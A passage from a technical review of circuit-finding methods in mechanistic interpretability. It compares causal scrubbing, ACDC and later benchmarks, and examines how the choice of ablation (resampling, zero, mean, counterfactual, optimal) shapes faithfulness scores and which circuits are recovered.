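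One would expect a stronger claim to get a lower score, but separate draws can raise it. Suppose a network's output contains random noise with variance σ², which reaches the output as two identical halves. In the intact network the halves always reinforce each other. If the experimenter draws them from different inputs, they partly cancel, and the variance becomes

σ²/4 + σ²/4 = σ²/2

Under a squared-error loss, the cost of the noise falls by half. The scrubbed network then looks better than it should.

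The parenthesis checker showed a similar pattern. The head that checks nesting depth reads every position in the string, and Redwood's hypothesis allowed each position's activation to come from a different string, as long as the strings gave the same result on the depth test at that position. This recovered 77%. The score rose to 81% when the researchers split each activation into two parts and sampled those separately, and to 84% with four parts.

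The extra detail raised the score without making the explanation more accurate. Some activations that passed the depth test still carried a sign that the string was unbalanced, and with up to 40 positions, a single such sign could change the network's answer. Mixing parts from several strings removed some of these signs. The researchers concluded that the improvement was not legitimate. The hypothesis also permits sampling the parts together, and an adversary who could insist on this would bring the score back to 77%.

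### The indirect object identification circuit

Both networks so far were tiny. A test on GPT-2 small used a circuit of attention heads that researchers had already identified for IOI. When those researchers had mean-ablated everything outside the circuit, the model kept 87% of its original logit difference, which is its score for the right name minus its score for the other name in the sentence.

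One of those researchers, while working at Redwood, tested the circuit with causal scrubbing. Paths in the circuit received the real prompt, and all other paths received a prompt with the same template but random names. The test treated the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the layers between the attention layers, as black boxes because the original work hadn't explained them.

Over 100 examples, the logit difference was 1.854 ± 2.127, or 50% ± 57 of the original. The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations, which describe how much individual examples vary. The uncertainty in the average is much smaller:

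standard error = 2.127 / √100 ≈ 0.21

That is a little under 6 percentage points, so chance in the choice of examples cannot plausibly explain the fall from 87% to 50%. The wide spread means that the circuit works much better on some prompts than on others. The researcher suspected that different names trigger different structures in the model. In the original model, the standard deviation was only about 30% of the average. Because each example used only one draw, the random choice of replacement names could also account for some of the increase in spread.

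The researcher gave two reasons for the gap between the scores. Resampling seemed to do more damage than mean ablation here, and causal scrubbing tests the circuit more strictly because it selects paths, while the earlier test selected whole components. For example, the circuit contains "name mover" heads, which copy a name to the output. In the earlier test, these heads could receive correct information from the circuit's induction heads by routes that aren't part of the explanation. Causal scrubbing cuts those routes. Because the ablation method and the strictness of the test changed together, the result doesn't show how much each contributed to the gap.

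A narrower hypothesis, which removed most of the MLPs' role in passing information between the circuit's heads, recovered 22% ± 64, with a standard error of about 6 points. The researcher concluded that the circuit was probably among the best small sets of paths for describing the behaviour, but that many other paths mattered too. The results made the explanation look weaker than the 87% figure had, but did not cast serious doubt on the original claims.

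### Tests with known answers

A low score on a real network is hard to judge because nobody knows the correct explanation. Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* by testing true and false hypotheses about small computational graphs they had built.

One graph added four digits in a fixed order. All 24 hypotheses about the order were tested, with 10,000 resamplings each. The correct hypothesis had a squared error of 0, compared with 68.2 for shuffled labels. Exchanging the first two digits made no difference, as expected, because the graph adds those two together first. Other exchanges raised the error, and hypotheses that got more of the additions wrong had higher errors, so the score ranked the hypotheses sensibly on this task.

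Causal scrubbing failed to reject a false hypothesis about a graph that made mistakes. The inputs were two random bits, and the right answer was 1 if the bits differed, but the graph returned the first bit. The false hypothesis said that it returned the second. Scrubbing kept the second bit and resampled the first, which left the graph wrong half the time, as before. Scheurer and colleagues count this as 100% recovered. But shuffling the labels also gave an error of 0.5, so there was no gap between the original and shuffled errors to recover, and the percentage has no real meaning.

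Their other example is more convincing. A graph adds up a list of numbers, the last of which is always +1 or −1, and then mistakenly adds 2. Its average absolute error is therefore 2, against 6 with shuffled labels. The false hypothesis says that the last number is irrelevant, so scrubbing resamples it:

- In a quarter of cases, −1 replaces +1 and the error falls to 0.
- In another quarter, +1 replaces −1 and the error rises to 4.
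- In the other half, the number stays the same and so does the error.

The average is still 2, so the hypothesis passes with 100%. Squared error would have exposed the problem, because its average would rise from 4 to 6. Looking at individual examples, as Scheurer and colleagues recommend, would also have exposed it.

Both failures depend on the graph performing badly enough for some replacements to improve its answers. Replacements can barely improve the parenthesis checker, which has a loss of 0.0003, but they can substantially improve a language model's predictions of web text.

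One of causal scrubbing's developers later suggested judging a hypothesis by the worst set of replacements it permits rather than by a random one. In the last example, the worst replacement for every input is +1, which would raise the average error from 2 to 3. However, the worst case may be a poorer measure of how wrong a hypothesis is, since a small inaccuracy could make the hypothesis look terrible.

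### Doubts about the percentages

A few months after the posts appeared, one of the developers wrote that their biggest regret was having thought they knew how to interpret the scores. "I don't really know what those numbers mean," they wrote. They would have been inclined to call an explanation basically correct if it had scored 95%. From the actual scores, they could tell that the explanations were incomplete, but not whether they were nearly good enough or close to useless. The developer proposed finding out by using the explanations for tasks such as finding inputs that fool the network or telling apart different mechanisms behind the same behaviour.

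This seems the right response to the results above, because an 86% on one scale cannot be ranked against a 72% on another. Even on a single scale, a researcher needs to know what the missing part would do.

In a later review, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research still considered the measure by far the most reasonable one available. Shlegeris thought its main contribution was negative results about interpretability. These results led the team to abandon interpretability work a few months later, and Shlegeris was glad they did. Few others had adopted the method, and Shlegeris thought this was because it is awkward to implement, makes explanations look bad, and serves a purpose the field did not care much about. Shlegeris also doubted that anyone would produce very faithful explanations of networks beyond toy models.

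One commenter agreed that low scores had discouraged people, but pointed to successes on small networks. An explanation of how a network does modular arithmetic had held up well under causal scrubbing, and other researchers had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to two interpretability puzzles. Another, Thomas Kwa, asked whether the pessimism also applied to finding a small circuit without explaining what its parts mean. The answer was that Shlegeris had meant explanations people can fully understand, and that the prospects for unlabelled circuits probably depend on the network and on how small the circuit has to be.

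## How ACDC uses resample ablation to find circuits

Causal scrubbing tests an explanation that researchers already have. To find a circuit, they usually had to replace activations one after another by hand. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues automated this search in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). They did part of the work at Redwood Research, with support from its REMIX programme.

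### The search

ACDC needs a computational graph of the network, a set of prompts that produce the behaviour, and a corrupted input for each prompt, which is a second prompt that lacks whatever produces the behaviour. The researcher also chooses a threshold, τ. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit. The search then runs backwards through the graph:

1. The network runs on the corrupted inputs, and the program stores all the activations.
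2. The circuit H starts out as the whole graph G. ACDC begins at the output node and considers the edges leading into it one at a time.
3. It replaces the activation on one edge with the stored activation from the corrupted input. Only the node at the end of that edge receives the replacement.
4. If the network's predictions get worse by less than τ, ACDC removes the edge, which carries the corrupted activation from then on. Otherwise the edge stays.
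5. ACDC moves back to the next node and repeats the process until it has covered the whole graph.

The measure of "worse" is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions. If the original network gives token t the probability P(t) and the altered network gives it Q(t), then

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) log [P(t) / Q(t)]

The sum runs over all tokens, and the result is zero only when the distributions are identical. Suppose the original network gives two names probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and replacing one activation makes them equal. The divergence is then 0.8 log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. ACDC averages this over the prompts and removes an edge if

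D(G‖H without the edge) − D(G‖H) < τ

The threshold limits how much each removal can raise the divergence, but not the total increase. With τ = 0.0575, removing 100 edges could in principle raise the divergence by up to 5.75, so researchers still need to check the finished circuit.

Conmy and colleagues preferred KL divergence to the logit difference because a circuit can have a larger logit difference than the full model. In one early run on IOI, the circuit's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0 as it shrank. KL divergence penalizes departures from the model's output in either direction.

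With τ = 0.0575, ACDC took eight minutes to find an IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. All nine of its attention heads were among the 26 that researchers had identified by hand. On the Greater-Than task, where the model completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, one run kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the circuit that earlier researchers had found.

ACDC can miss important heads because it tests edges one at a time. Suppose two heads each output 1, and the next step needs only one of them to be 1. Replacing the first head's output with 0 changes nothing, so ACDC removes that edge. Replacing the second head's output now changes the answer, so ACDC keeps that edge. The finished circuit contains only one of the two equally important heads, and which one depends on the order of the search.

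### Choosing the corrupted input

Conmy and colleagues gave two reasons for making resampling the default. They cited Redwood's argument that zero and mean ablation take a network too far from the activations it actually produces, and they noted that more interpretability projects had used interchange interventions. They repeated their experiments with zero ablation, but not with mean ablation.

ACDC's "corrupted" activations come from two different kinds of input. Two of the test networks are tiny transformers made with tracr, a program that compiles a known algorithm into a network's weights. For these, the researchers shuffled the dataset to pair each input with another from the same data. This is close to the random draw in Redwood's method.

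For IOI, they paired each prompt with a corrupted version designed for the purpose. In the original, John and Mary might go to a store, where Mary gives a bottle of milk to someone the model has to name. In the corrupted version, Alice and Bob go to the store, and Charlie gives the milk. The sentence is otherwise the same, but the names are random and none appears twice, so there is no right answer. Replacing an activation with the one from the corrupted prompt removes information about the names and about which one was repeated, while leaving almost everything else in place.

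Li and Janson call this second kind counterfactual ablation, and their measurements suggest that it differs greatly from ordinary resampling. For the median component on IOI, the loss increase under the best constant replacement was only 17.7% of the increase under ordinary resampling, but 88.9% of the increase under counterfactual ablation. Counterfactual ablation may do less damage because a designed prompt matches the original nearly everywhere, so it is much less likely to feed the network contradictory information. It may also delete less information, since the replacement still depends on the original input and can reveal something about it. Either way, the finding that most of the damage from resampling comes from misleading values doesn't apply to ACDC's IOI experiments.

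Designing such prompts takes judgement. Li and Janson point out that suitable pairs may be hard or impossible to construct for some tasks, especially broad ones.

### A narrow version of causal scrubbing

Conmy and colleagues describe ACDC as a search over a small class of causal scrubbing hypotheses, which specify only which paths matter. Under these hypotheses, a node that matters has a different value for every input, so causal scrubbing has nothing to swap there. Everything that doesn't matter takes its activation from the same second input. For each edge, ACDC compares the current hypothesis with one that leaves out the edge, and removes the edge if the score is not much worse without it.

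This restriction avoids treeification, which can make the computation required for causal scrubbing grow exponentially. Each of ACDC's tests is quick, although a realistic network requires many of them. But the restriction also means that ACDC doesn't test what the circuit computes. It might keep an edge between two heads, but it can't distinguish between competing explanations of what information passes along that edge. Using one corrupted input for all the removed edges also preserves the correlations between them, so ACDC never tests whether the circuit would still work without those correlations.

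Conmy and colleagues suggest using ACDC for a first, coarse search and causal scrubbing for detailed claims about what each node represents.

### How well each ablation recovers known circuits

Conmy and colleagues compared resampling with zero ablation by checking how closely the circuits ACDC found with each method matched known circuits. They ran ACDC at many thresholds and plotted the true positive rate (the share of edges in the known circuit that ACDC keeps) against the false positive rate (the share of all other edges that it keeps). The area under this receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, called the AUC, is 1 if some threshold perfectly separates the known circuit's edges from the others.

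| Task | Corrupted activations | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.906 |
| Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.539 |
| tracr: proportion of x's | 0.679 | 1.000 |
| tracr: reversing a list | 0.200 | 1.000 |

In the Docstring task, a small language model fills in the next variable name in a Python function's documentation. The first three rows use KL divergence. The tracr networks don't output probabilities, so ACDC instead used the distance between the network's output and the correct answer.

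In calculating these AUCs, Conmy and colleagues assumed the worst curve consistent with the data between measured points. A method that only ever returned an empty circuit or the whole network would therefore score 0, whereas guessing usually gives an AUC of 0.5. So the score of 0.200 doesn't show that ACDC was systematically choosing the wrong edges.

Resampling did better than zero ablation on all three language-model tasks, and by a wide margin on IOI. But the advantage partly depends on the measure ACDC optimizes. When Conmy and colleagues replaced KL divergence with each task's own measure, zero ablation scored slightly higher on Greater-Than (0.491 to 0.461).

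The choice of ablation also changed which search method looked best. The ACDC paper compared ACDC with Subnetwork Probing, which learns which components to keep, and Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP), which ranks components by a gradient-based estimate of their importance. On IOI, ACDC scored 0.869 and HISP 0.789 with corrupted activations, but ACDC scored 0.539 and HISP 0.792 with zero ablation.

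### Where zero ablation did better

The first tracr network reads a list and outputs, at each position, the proportion of items so far that are "x". It uses one edge from the input to an attention head only for the position of each item. Resample ablation can't detect information that the original and replacement inputs share. Positions are the same in every input, so swapping in an activation from another list leaves them intact and the edge appears unimportant. Zero ablation destroys the position information, which shows that the edge matters.

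Conmy and colleagues had included this edge in the known circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* reports a second comparison in which the known circuits contained only the edges that resampling should detect. ACDC and both competing methods, adapted to work on edges, then recovered the two tracr circuits perfectly. Much of the apparent failure therefore came from comparing the results of one kind of ablation with a circuit that was correct for another kind.

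Conmy and colleagues say they randomized position information in the corrupted tracr inputs because ACDC otherwise missed the parts that depend only on position. If this applied to the runs in the table, as their description suggests, shared positions can't fully explain the low scores. The later comparison used new software, so it doesn't settle what went wrong in the original runs.

Zero ablation also had an advantage on induction. For this task, Conmy and colleagues measured the KL divergence between each circuit and the full model, a two-layer transformer with 305 edges, instead of comparing ACDC's circuits with a known one. All three search methods generally found circuits with lower divergence when they used zeros.

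The researchers were unsure why a seemingly more destructive replacement would work better. They guessed that some components hurt performance on the task, and that zeroing disrupts these components more. GPT-2 small does have such components, called "negative name mover" heads, which lower the score of the right name on IOI. But the guess remains untested on the induction model.

A control experiment gives some reason not to prefer zero ablation on this evidence alone. Conmy and colleagues shuffled weights inside the network, which destroyed its ability to do the task, and then used each method to look for a circuit that reproduced the original behaviour. Ideally, every method would fail. Subnetwork Probing and HISP made some progress with zero ablation, and Subnetwork Probing also made some with corrupted activations. A low divergence can therefore arise partly because the search builds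 something that the original network doesn't contain.

The results on language models have a related problem, because nobody knows the true circuits. Researchers chose their own ablation methods when they found the reference circuits. The Greater-Than researchers used corrupted inputs, and the Docstring researchers put activations from normal prompts into runs on corrupted ones. The IOI researchers searched by resampling but tested the finished circuit with mean ablation. Resampling may do better in the table partly because similar methods were used to find the reference circuits. Conmy and colleagues warn that these circuits probably include unnecessary edges and omit important ones.

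### Scores that change with the ablation

The same difficulty affects faithfulness, the usual measure of how well a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything else is ablated. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* retested the IOI circuit with several reasonable methods. Resampling gave significantly lower scores than mean ablation when replacing whole components. When replacing individual edges, the difference was not statistically significant, but the scores were much higher overall. With edges restricted to particular positions in the text, the median score was well above 100%, meaning that the circuit typically favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.

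Resampling from a corrupted input can push a model toward a particular answer. In one task, the model must name the sport that a famous athlete plays, out of three possibilities. After mean ablation of the whole model, it was right about a third of the time, as expected from guessing. After resampling, it was right 0% of the time, because the corrupted prompt always named an athlete from a different sport, so the replacement supplied a wrong answer as well as removing the right one. A circuit that scores 0% under this test could be anything from useless to slightly too weak to overcome the wrong answer.

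Li and Janson's optimal ablation is meant to avoid such false signals by replacing a component's output with the constant that does the least damage. They report that it produces smaller circuits with lower loss than earlier ablation methods, and that whole circuits lose much less performance under it than under counterfactual ablation. It also needs no corrupted prompts. But because the constants are fitted to the task, they may compensate for missing components in ways the original network never does, even though they can't carry information about a particular input.

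### Benchmarks since 2025

Researchers have since tried to compare methods under common conditions. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which assigns a fixed counterfactual input to every example. Its circuit tests cover four tasks, including IOI and arithmetic, on models with up to 8 billion parameters. They define faithfulness as

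f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference, C the circuit, N the full network and ∅ the network with everything ablated. One of the benchmark's two main scores is the average distance between f and 1 over many circuit sizes, so a score of 0 is best.

The results don't include ACDC. Most of the methods in them instead estimate the effect of replacing activations from gradients, which is far cheaper than testing every edge. The basic version, edge attribution patching (EAP), multiplies the difference between an edge's normal and replacement activations by the gradient of the task measure. Mueller and colleagues ran EAP with three kinds of replacement:

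| Task and model | Counterfactual | Mean | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

Counterfactual ablation beat mean ablation on all 11 combinations of task and model. But the benchmark also evaluates every circuit with counterfactual ablation, so Mueller and colleagues expected circuits found with it to do well. They also trained a network to contain a known IOI circuit, and there mean ablation did better, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.78, compared with 0.77 for optimal ablation and 0.73 for counterfactual ablation. The differences are small and come from a single network, but this is the only comparison in the benchmark that doesn't depend on an ablation at evaluation time.

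*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on the same benchmark, again with counterfactual ablation throughout. One team recalculated edge scores on resampled training data and discarded edges whose effect was sometimes positive and sometimes negative. Another combined scores from several methods. The best entries reached 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 small, compared with 0.03 for the strongest gradient-based baselines. This leaves little room for improvement on this task, at least under this ablation.

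In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) tested whether a method finds the same circuit twice. They used corrupted prompts, and also tried mean ablation and random noise of different strengths. Even when they measured the effect of each edge exactly, it varied greatly from one input to another. Resampling the data, rewording the prompts or altering the replacement changed the circuits substantially. They recommend repeating the search on many resampled datasets and reporting how much the circuits vary.

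*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026), which also uses corrupted-input activations, traces some of this variation to the wording of the prompts. On a subject-verb agreement task in GPT-2 small, the circuits for individual prompts fell into two groups according to the sentence template. The groups had almost no overlap, so averaging over templates would mix different circuits.

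They consider another kind of variation mostly harmless. Faithfulness is the circuit's effect divided by the full model's effect, so it can become very large when the full model's effect is small. If the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1, the score is 10,000%. This probably helps explain why *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* found IOI prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

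In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested ACDC by using it with resample ablation to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a token from an earlier sequence. In the corrupted inputs, random tokens replaced the repeated part that signalled which token to copy.

ACDC found different circuits when the prompts used rarer or more common words, and even in repeated runs with equally common words. Yet the circuits seemed to do the same job. Edges found only with one group of words also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The different circuits are therefore poor evidence of different mechanisms. When several sets of edges work well enough, small changes in the data can determine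 which edges ACDC removes first.

Makou and colleagues also found that ACDC did much better than EAP-IG, a popular gradient-based method, at the same circuit size. In models with more than 160 million parameters, ACDC's circuits recovered 79–99% of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG's recovered only 2–15%. Mueller and colleagues had found EAP-IG the best method overall, but they tested different tasks and didn't include ACDC. How edges are selected may also matter, since simply taking the highest-scoring ones can leave disconnected pieces. ACDC also needed a lot of compute, with the full set of extractions taking about 736 hours of GPU time.

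Researchers continue to use both approaches. In *CircuitKIT*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) present a software toolkit that includes ACDC and 12 other search methods, with EAP-IG as the recommended default. They warn that published faithfulness scores are hard to compare because each project's software fixes its own ablation. They also say the main practical obstacle to studying ordinary datasets is the need for paired prompts, and their toolkit includes two methods that work without corrupted inputs.
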